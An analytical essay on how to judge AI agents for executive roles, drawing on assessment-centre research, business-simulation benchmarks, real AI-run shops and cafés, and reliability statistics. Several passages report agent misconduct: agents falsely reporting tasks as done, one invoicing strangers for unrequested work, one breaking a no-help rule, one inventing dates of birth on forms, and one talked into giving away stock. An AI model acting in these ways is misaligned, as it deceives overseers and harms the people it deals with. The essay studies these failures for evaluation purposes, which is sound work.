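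Another weakness is that time-span depends only on the longest task, so a forester who plants oaks may have a longer time-span than the head of a hospital. More importantly for measuring executives, Jaques rated jobs, not the people in them. If a job has a ten-year time-span, the board may not learn for ten years whether it chose well, and knowing the time-span doesn't help it choose.

### When experience teaches judgment

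When results take years to arrive, a board might rely on the intuition of experienced people instead. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, disagreed for years about how far to trust intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for available cues to indicate what will happen, and people must have the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

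Firefighters meet both conditions reasonably well, because buildings burn in recurring patterns and a commander who misreads a fire usually finds out within minutes. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead mostly don't meet them. They can still feel confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

Only some executive work meets these conditions. The chief executives in the Harvard study averaged 37 meetings a week, so over ten years each would have attended well over 15,000. People's reactions are fairly regular and often immediate, so executives may well develop a good intuition for when a colleague is hiding bad news. Strategic decisions meet the conditions much less well. Few executives close more than a handful of plants, each in a different market, and by the time the results are known, tariffs and recalls have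 affected them. An executive can therefore be an expert at running a meeting about a plant closure but have no special skill at deciding whether to close the plant.

A director who has spent thirty years judging strategies on boards has also received little clear feedback on which of those judgments were right. Benchmarks that treat an expert's verdict on a strategy as the correct answer therefore rely on judgment that has seldom been clearly tested against results.

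As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped judge candidates for officer training by watching groups of them tackle a physical obstacle with no appointed leader. Reports from the officer school showed the assessors' predictions were nearly worthless, but the assessors felt just as confident about the next group. Watching people in an artificial exercise evidently doesn't guarantee a good prediction, although the best-known study of managers got better results with a similar approach.

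### Days of exercises and years of waiting

In 1956 the psychologist Douglas Bray began following 422 young men at AT&T's telephone companies. 274 were college graduates, and the other 148 had no degree and had worked their way up into lower management. In groups of twelve, the men spent three and a half days at an assessment centre, a programme of simulated work exercises and tests in which several trained assessors watch each candidate. Each man had three hours to deal with 25 items from a manager's in-tray. The men also ran a small toy business together, held a discussion without a leader, sat written tests and were interviewed.

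The assessors then predicted whether each man would reach middle management within ten years. Bray's team kept the predictions from the men's bosses, so a good prediction couldn't help anyone get promoted. Bray and Donald Grant reported the first results for 269 of the men in *The Assessment Center in the Measurement of Potential for Business Management* (1966), and follow-ups continued for decades, many of them with Ann Howard. The table gives the share of each group that had reached middle management.

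| Group | By 1965 | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates predicted to reach it | 48% | 89% |
| Other graduates | 11% | 66% |
| Non-graduates predicted to reach it | 32% | 63% |
| Other non-graduates | 5% | 18% |

Taking graduates and non-graduates together, 43 of the 103 men the assessors had picked (42%) were in middle management by 1965, compared with 12 of the other 166 (7%). That is an impressive result for three and a half days of observation.

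How good the predictions look depends on when we check them. Among graduates, the gap between the two groups shrank from 37 percentage points in 1965 to 23 after sixteen years, because most graduates were eventually promoted. The assessors had partly predicted how soon a graduate would be promoted, not just whether. Among non-graduates, the gap grew from 27 points to 45. Checking whether an assessment works therefore also takes years. A researcher who stopped in 1965 would have overrated the exercises for graduates and underrated them for non-graduates.

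### Predicting promotion or predicting performance

Keeping the predictions secret removed one source of contamination, but Richard Klimoski and William Strickland pointed to another in *Assessment Centers: Valid or Merely Prescient* (1977). Most studies had checked the predictions against promotion or salary. If assessors favored the same traits as the bosses who decided promotions, they could predict promotions accurately without knowing who would manage well.

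Suppose the assessors and the bosses both favour tall men who speak confidently. The assessors pick these men, the bosses promote them, and the prediction comes true even if quieter men would have run the telephone companies better. Keeping the assessments secret from the bosses doesn't prevent this, because the two groups can share a bias without communicating. AT&T's study is quite open to this objection, since its assessors were asked to predict promotion.

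Later research supports the objection only in part. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined 107 correlations from 50 studies. After statistical corrections, assessment-centre scores correlated .53 with ratings of a person's potential, .36 with career advancement and .36 with ratings of job performance. If assessors predicted only promotion, their scores should have correlated much less with performance than with advancement. But the high figure for potential is what Klimoski and Strickland would expect, since a rating of potential is largely a guess about who will be promoted.

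The performance ratings came mostly from supervisors, who may also like confident speakers, so even the .36 could partly reflect that shared preference. To rule this out, researchers would need measures that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, and for managers those are mostly financial results, which luck distorts.

More recent estimates are lower. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier researchers had often overcorrected their estimates, and put the correlation between assessment centre scores and job performance at .29. The correlation for structured interviews, which cost far less, was .42. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .29 means that the higher-scoring of two candidates performs better about 59% of the time. That is useful to a company that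 hires hundreds of managers, but it is weak evidence for choosing one chief executive.

### The model has changed before the result arrives

A human executive remains roughly the same person while the results come in. Matt Levatich left Harley-Davidson before the savings started, but a company considering hiring him in 2024 could still have learned something about him from the York plant. An agent's results may arrive when hardly anyone would still choose the model that produced them.

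In September, Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released major models in one week, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. By the end of November, testers were using GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. At this pace, a one-year trial of an agent would span several such updates, and the six or seven years that the plant decision needed would span dozens.

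An old model's result can't safely be treated as a minimum for a new model, because the new model may do worse. The AI company Andon Labs makes Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The company's co-founder Petersson (2026) said in a talk titled *Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on the benchmark than Claude Opus 4.7. The team first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Petersson then found an explanation in Anthropic's documentation. By his account, it stated that the company had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. That may be the cause, but nobody has tested it by putting the training back.

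If the developer still offers the old model, a company could also keep using it because of its record, but would give up whatever the newer models do better. A board can't do the same with a chief executive, because people change over the years.

### A simulated year in an hour

Simulation avoids the delay because the consequences arrive in simulated time. The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten real hours, and the longest-lasting model got through 222 simulated days.

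No single step is hard, so the test mostly measures whether the agent keeps acting sensibly. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, the agent thought its orders had arrived before they had and couldn't restock the machine. It announced that the business was closed, then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee. These models are old now, but such a failure would be easy to miss in a test of only a few steps.

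One person also played, for five hours, and finished with $844. One player is weak evidence about people in general. The scores also aren't quite comparable, because the person covered 67 simulated days, while Claude was still making sales after an average of 102. However, the person made steady sales to the end, which none of the models managed on average.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compresses time much further. Each of twelve models ran a startup for a simulated year three times, starting each run with $200,000 and eight employees and choosing which contracts to take. Runs averaged 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 minutes for GPT-5.4. By the published averages, all 36 runs took under eleven hours and cost about $460, although 14 ended early in bankruptcy.

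The simulation deliberately includes delayed consequences. About a third of the contracts come from clients who offer high pay and then secretly increase the amount of work, so that the agent misses the deadline. The agent has to identify these clients from its own failures and write down who they are, because the harness keeps only the last 20 turns and a page of notes. Finishing work for a good client builds trust, which can eventually halve the work on later contracts, but an agent that takes the best-paid contract every week doesn't get this benefit.

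Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) finished with more than $1 million on average, two others made smaller profits, and seven ended below their starting capital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. An evaluator who read only the agent's plans would have missed it.

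The instructions are partly to blame, however. They tell the agent to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", although they also warn that employees who work on two tasks do each at half speed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best by working out that it should mostly take one task at a time. The score therefore partly reflects whether an agent disregards questionable advice in its instructions. Executives need that skill too, but the benchmark probably wasn't designed to measure it.

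### What a fast simulation leaves out

Compressing time doesn't help with consequences that come after the simulation ends. If Harley-Davidson had been a simulated company scored on its cash after a year, as in YC-Bench, or even after the 500 days of CEO-Bench, the run would have ended by June 2019. The score would have included much of the cost of closing the plant and none of the savings, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher than one that closed the plant. Designers could easily add more simulated years, but they would have to guess what motorcycles and tariffs would be like in 2024, and the score would depend on those guesses.

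Simulated companies also tend to satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than real ones do. In Vending-Bench, a language model sets three numbers for each product (its usual price, its usual sales and how strongly sales react to price). A formula with some random noise then calculates each day's sales, which the agent sees the next morning. In YC-Bench, the rules are completely deterministic. An agent can learn such a world by trial and error, which is difficult to do in real strategy. A high score therefore shows that an agent can learn a regular environment with fairly prompt feedback, and an evaluator should be cautious about extending that result to decisions that have neither.

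The newer Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard had GPT-6 Astra first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. On its *Vending-Bench 2* page, Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and concludes that the best models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But scores from a group of experienced shopkeepers who had played the game would be a more convincing comparison than an estimate.

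Other groups have built similar tests for online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several and notes that they score agents mainly by how much money the agents accumulate. Testing an agent in several simulators can show whether its success depends on the quirks of one. Doing well in all of them is better evidence of general business skill, although simulators written with similar assumptions could all be wrong in the same way.

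### Shops with real money

Anthropic and Andon Labs followed the simulation with Project Vend, a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how the simulated results carried over. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money in its first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

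Vending-Bench couldn't have revealed this weakness, because it simulates customers with a demand formula and they can't ask for discounts. Human customers kept exploiting it. At *The Wall Street Journal*, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters also talked it into giving away its stock. At Anthropic, the business eventually became profitable after Andon Labs added a second agent as its boss, which set targets such as making no sales at a loss. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* gives another possible reason, which is that customers had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

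The trials then became larger. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines, run by six different models, with total sales of more than $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that this figure is sales, not profit. In 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both with human staff.

The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and a Gemini agent called Mona in charge. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in May that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu.

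The company hoped in May that the losses mostly reflected set-up costs, a reasonable view after four weeks. Seven months after the opening, the café was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that model fees matched or exceeded the takings on many days. The extra months showed that the losses were not confined to the opening weeks, but not which model was responsible for them, because the café had changed models in the meantime.

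Andon Labs had replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 after a few months, and Petersson said the new model seemed to do better. Gemini had agreed to a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 was much harder to exploit. But Gemini ran the café while newspapers were writing about its opening, and GPT-5.5 took over when it was quieter, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers have the same difficulty judging new chief executives, who inherit both the firm and its circumstances. GPT-5.5 also made a mistake that better cash results would not excuse. It concluded that the opening hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, when the café was closed.

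The San Francisco shop had more money and more time. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. The founders said they then only observed, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. By September the shop had few customers and was losing money quickly, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

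### Three-day businesses

Shorter trials can include more businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers. One was idle for more than 40 hours. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for $12,350 of work they hadn't asked for, and the researchers stopped it and cancelled the invoices. If the researchers had waited, a few of the strangers might have paid and Qwen might have come first. The researchers were clearly right to intervene, but as a result the final balances don't show what the agents would have earned if left alone.

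Andon Labs ran a larger version that started on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results by model:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
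|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by spending little and selling nothing. It turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor available in time, because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Individual businesses on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page show the same pattern. A printer of funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, while a business called Exhibit Volume made none and lost $18.

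Ranking three-day-old businesses by profit repeats the mistake of judging Harley-Davidson's plant closure by its 2018 accounts. Advertising costs money immediately, while any returning customers come later. Claude Fable 5.2 might have overtaken the others by the spring or kept losing money on every sale. Only 1.7% of the clicks on its adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, so it had room to improve, but 77 hours was too short to tell whether it would have.

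The amount of human help also varies a lot. Astra asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow any, while Gemini completed steps that the other models tried to hand to a person. Gemini's independence wasn't entirely good, since it completed some of these steps by inventing dates of birth for sign-up forms. In the shops, people serve the customers, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that Andon Labs formally employs the staff. Human help doesn't make the trials unfair, since human executives depend on other people for nearly everything. But an evaluator should record who corrected which mistakes, because the agent looks more dependable than it is when, for example, a barista quietly reorders the bread.

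### Does simulated success predict real success?

Agents have got much better at running simulated shops, while the real shops they run have mostly lost money. This doesn't prove that the simulations are misleading, because the real businesses used different models, some of them older, and many small cafés run by people also lose money in their first year. A fair test would run the same agents in both settings to see whether those that do better in the simulation also do better in reality.

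None of these trials does that, and no published study seems to have done so. The nearest match is that GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September and its successor came first in the 77-hour trial. But the successor came first by avoiding business, and with only three models, each had a one-in-three chance of coming first by luck.

AT&T's study shows roughly what a proper check would need. Researchers would record each agent's simulation score, keep it from the people who run and supply the real businesses, assign agents to businesses at random, and wait for the results. They would also have to include agents with poor scores, as the Army Air Force did when it sent even its weakest applicants into pilot training. Otherwise, companies will deploy only the top-ranked agents, whose scores will be too close together to show much about whether they predict results. Measuring an agent's success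 by how many companies adopt it would repeat the error that Klimoski and Strickland warned about, because buyers look at benchmark scores.

If simulation scores correlated .3 with real results, about as well as assessment centre scores do for people, a study would need around 85 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. With a correlation of .5, it would need about 29. Running the same model in different harnesses could supply some of these agents, but a year-long trial with 29 real shops is expensive, and new models would replace most of the agents before it ended.

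As a cheaper compromise, Petersson proposes copying a real business's history up to some moment and letting the agent continue from there in simulation. Andon Labs did this with a radio station whose Gemini agent had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The agents start from real circumstances, but everything after the copy is invented, so the method works better for testing a single decision than a year of trading.

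Researchers could use the same copies to test the simulator. Andon Labs could copy the café on the first of a month, simulate the next four weeks a few dozen times with the same model in charge, and compare the simulated takings with the real café's. If the real figure regularly fell outside the simulated range, the researchers would know within a month that the simulator was wrong about the café's customers.

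## How many trials it takes to show that serious failures are rare

Even a simulator that matched the café's takings exactly would mostly show how an agent does on ordinary days. A company about to give an agent control of its bank account also needs to know how it does on the worst days. An agent's dependability therefore includes how severe its failures are as well as how often they happen. Ordering too many rubber gloves every week wastes a little money, but paying a huge forged invoice even once in ten years could ruin the company.

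Expected cost combines the two:

expected cost of failure per decision = probability of failure × average cost of a failure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same product to score what they call safety, with a severity score in place of money. A minor rule violation scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. A severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, which seems far too little for an executive's job, where one mistake can easily do ten thousand times as much damage as another. But they keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

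### At least once or every time

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then over k tries:

probability of succeeding at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability of succeeding every time = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries (the chance that it fails all ten is one in ten billion), but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding every time.

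The first figure is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt. A mathematician can run an agent ten times and let a computer check the proofs, so one correct proof is enough. An executive who negotiates with ten customers has to do well every time, and can't discard the meetings that went badly.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports results for twelve models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as adding a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. Each model tried each task 20 times. GPT-5.4 did best, succeeding in 65.36% of its runs. It completed 91.12% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.25% (128 tasks) all 20 times.

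If GPT-5.4 had had the same 65.36% chance of success on each of the 507 tasks, it would have completed about 0.02% of them in all 20 runs, which probably means none. It completed 128 in all 20 because some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible. An average can hide such differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of their runs, but Claude completed 70 tasks every time and Kimi only 16, while Kimi completed more tasks at least once. Claude is the better choice for a company that can find out in advance which tasks it handles well, while Kimi is better if someone can check every attempt and keep the best.

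Even 20 successes in 20 trials are weaker evidence of reliability than they look. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task succeeds in all 20 trials about 12% of the time, so GPT-5.4 will probably fail some of those 128 tasks eventually.

### A workday with nothing missed

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on whole days of simulated office work, and counts a day as solved only if the agent meets every duty and does nothing the rules forbid. The benchmark has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works one nine-hour day at each company. It has routine duties and a project that spans several departments and includes parts only its colleagues can complete. New events also arrive during the day.

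Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. If Claude tried each day once, it solved 39 of the 56, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The scoring rule is strict, and a competent office worker would probably fail some of these days too. As in DAYJOB, a trivial omission counts as much as a disastrous mistake, so the score doesn't measure how serious the failures were.

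Partial credit again makes agents look much better. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave coding agents 101 assignments in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of whether the requested changes worked, but they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Part of the problem was poor follow-up. Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew about, and agents left deferred questions unasked.

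If Claude Fable 5.2's days in ORGWorld were independent, it would have five good days in a row 16% of the time (0.696^5) and twenty in a row, about a working month, 0.07% of the time.

But real working days probably aren't independent, and assuming they are could make the estimate too high or too low. An agent may do much better at some companies than others, as GPT-5.4 did on some tasks. In the extreme case, Claude would succeed every day at 69.6% of companies and never at the rest, so its chance of five good days at a randomly chosen company would be 69.6%.

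The chance could also be lower than 16%. Each simulated company is new to the agent, but in a real company the agent has to deal on Tuesday with the consequences of what it did on Monday. It might have got through Monday by promising several colleagues an answer the next day, or left a mistake in the accounts that nobody checks until Friday. Running one simulated company for five days without resetting it would show which effect is larger.

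### Easy questions, asked again

Agents can also fail at tasks they can normally do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, grouped in families of four closely related questions. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average dropped to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

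These figures overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An agent that reads its company's accounts as text would avoid most of these errors, but one that reads charts in board papers might not.

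### Do better agents fail less unpredictably?

Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate dependability from average ability. They measured consistency (whether an agent gets the same result when it tries again), robustness (how well it copes with faulty tools or reworded instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task.

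Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall dependability score rose only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same instructions were worded differently. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

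The slow progress partly reflects how the study scores consistency. For each task, the formula is:

outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on every task therefore falls from .64 to 0, although any employer would prefer the improved agent. This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on ability, but an unchanged score doesn't mean that agents fail as often as before. The chance of succeeding every time is more useful to an employer, because an agent can't raise it by failing consistently.

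Their work on predictability matters more for executive posts. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident, and recent models are noticeably better at this. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which decisions a person should check. To help with that choice, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The models generally got better at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

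### The rule of three

These tests are too small to show that serious failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

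p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The 26 airline tasks, with five runs each, make 130 runs. If a model committed no severe violations in any of them, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3%, even if all the runs were independent.

An agent has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the tester plans to allow one failure, the test needs about 475 trials. If the tester changes the agent's instructions after a failure, or the developer releases a new model, the earlier successes no longer count because a different agent achieved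 them.

The 300 trials should also use 300 different situations. Suppose a tester puts an agent in 30 situations and runs it ten times in each. If the situation alone determines whether the agent fails, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Inventing 300 realistic crises for a chief executive is a lot of work.

Even so, Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $386, and at that price 300 simulated companies would cost only about $116,000. A human executive who made one major decision a month would need 25 years to make 300.

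### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Suppose one agent makes a $1,000 mistake in 1 of every 100 decisions, and another makes a $10 million mistake in 1 of every 10,000. The first agent's mistakes cost an average of $10 per decision, and the second's cost $1,000. In 300 trials, the first agent has a 95% chance of failing at least once, while the second has only a 3% chance. A company that compares them this way will probably choose the second agent because it looks safer, even though its mistakes cost a hundred times as much per decision.

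Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At $386 each, these trials would cost $11.6 million, more than the failure itself. Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter target from the US aviation regulator, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

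Trials alone can't establish a rate that low. Engineers can also study how a system might fail, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. This is much harder with an agent, because nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates and calculate how often the whole will fail.

A tester can do better by staging the dangerous situations. Suppose the $10 million mistake happens only when someone sends a convincing forged payment instruction. A forgery comes up once in 1,000 decisions, and the agent falls for it one time in ten. A random sample of 300 decisions will most likely contain no forgeries. If the tester stages 30 of them instead, the agent has a 96% chance of falling for at least one. The tester can then multiply the agent's failure rate on staged forgeries by how often real ones occur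 to estimate how often the agent would make the mistake in practice.

This method finds only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and evaluators may have to guess how often forgeries occur. But it is a far better use of 30 trials than testing the agent on 30 ordinary workdays.

Copies of an agent can also gather experience quickly once companies use it. If 1,000 companies each have the same agent make one major decision a day, they will see 30,000 decisions in a month. They would soon discover a 1-in-10,000 failure, at least if they reported their failures, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, but by then some companies would have lost $10 million. Copying can also make failures worse, because a thousand copies of one agent might all fall for the same forgery on the same day, which a thousand human executives would rarely do. The expected loss could be the same as with people, but insurers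 and banks would find it much harder to absorb a loss that hits every company at once.

### How often human decisions fail

Demanding that agents meet a standard no executive has met would be unreasonable, but the human standard is hard to determine. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, followed 356 decisions by managers at medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada and concluded that half the decisions failed. Nearly two-thirds of the managers were chief executives or other top officers. The decisions included buying hospital equipment, launching products and restructuring companies.

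Nutt asked a top executive at each organisation to suggest a current decision, then interviewed the person who had made it and someone else who knew about it. These two informants corrected a written summary until it matched their recollections, and Nutt dropped cases where their accounts didn't agree. Two years after the decision first took effect, informants reported whether the organisation was still using it. Half of the decisions were in full use, and 62% had lasted the two years in at least some form, so 38% failed by the looser measure.

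The main weakness is that Nutt mostly judged success by whether a decision was used. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it, even if it later lost a lot of money. Harley-Davidson's plant closure would count as a success if the work moved to York and stayed there for two years, whatever the effect on profits. An executive who recognised a mistake and reversed it within months would be recorded as having failed, even though doing so is often good judgment. Nutt did find that decisions in use tended to be rated as more valuable, but the people responsible for carrying out the decisions gave those ratings.

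The sample may be unrepresentative too. Executives chose which decisions to discuss and could leave out embarrassing ones. Nutt's later book, *Why Decisions Fail*, draws on more than 400 decisions, and in it he warns that the true failure rate may be higher because organisations tend to cover up failures. But executives may also have suggested difficult decisions because those made better stories, which would push the measured rate up.

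Nutt blames failures mainly on managers' methods rather than bad luck. When managers issued an order, 35% of decisions ended up in full use, compared with 92% when they first showed people why a change was needed. But managers may resort to orders when they already expect resistance, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Use also depends partly on whether staff accept a decision, so it isn't surprising that persuading them helps.

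Even if the 50% is accurate, it isn't a sensible pass mark for agents, because most decisions that organisations abandon don't threaten to bankrupt them. A better comparison would be how often executives make ruinous decisions, but Nutt's sample is too small to measure that well. Even if none of the 356 decisions had ruined its organisation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8% by the rule of three.

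Boards appoint chief executives without 300 clean trials, partly for reasons that don't apply to agents. A person can lose a career or go to prison, and directors have long experience of how people go wrong. They have much less experience of agents, which can write an excellent strategy paper and then order tomatoes for a menu that doesn't use them. So it seems reasonable to ask for more test evidence about an agent than about a person, but not for proof of a failure rate so low that no human executive could demonstrate it.

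### Review, spending limits and reversible decisions

Companies can also use a less dependable agent if they limit the damage it can do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that make mistakes, because someone reviews the code before it takes effect.

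Review can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a reviewer catches nine in ten serious mistakes, an agent that makes one in 1,000 decisions causes harm only once in 10,000. The company then needs 3,000 clean trials to show that the agent's own rate is below 1 in 1,000, instead of the 30,000 needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. It can check the reviewer by planting some mistakes. A spending limit also reduces testing, because it caps the loss from each failure. If no decision can lose more than $5,000, a failure rate of 1% costs an average of at most $50 per decision, and 300 clean trials are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. The company also needs a limit on total spending, or the agent could lose $5,000 a thousand times. Some decisions are easy to undo, such as a bad price that a shop can reverse the next morning if someone notices it.

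These measures suit much of a company's daily work, for which 300 trials may be plenty, but they suit the most important executive decisions much less well. A company that has closed a plant and dismissed its workers can't easily reopen it, and a spending limit low enough to prevent the closure would leave the decision with people. Mergers and sales of whole divisions are similar.

The board can review such a decision in advance, but it relies on the executive's account of the facts, and agents' accounts are often wrong. Xuan found that 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. Microsoft describes an agent that tells a hotel guest it has added a quiet-room request to the booking when it hasn't. A reviewer who reads only the agent's message will approve good and bad work alike. Planting obvious mistakes therefore can't establish the nine-in-ten catch rate,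 because the dangerous mistakes are the ones the agent describes convincingly.

Review also takes time that executives often don't have. A promise to a union or an ill-judged remark to a lender has its effect as soon as the other person hears it. A company could have someone approve every sentence an agent says in a negotiation, but then using the agent would have little advantage over sending that person.

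Review is least useful when the agent fails to act at all. A payment above the limit triggers a request for approval, but an agent that overlooks a new competitor or never asks why the company's best engineers are leaving gives the board nothing to review. The board may not find out until the engineers have gone.

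## How executives and agents behave when they know they are measured

Executives usually know when a board is testing or reviewing them, and they may work differently because of it. Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, what people can do when someone is watching and they are trying hard, and typical performance, what they do day to day. Directors who see a chief executive only at board meetings see something close to maximum performance, while the executive's assistant sees typical performance.

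### Fast cashiers and ordinary shifts

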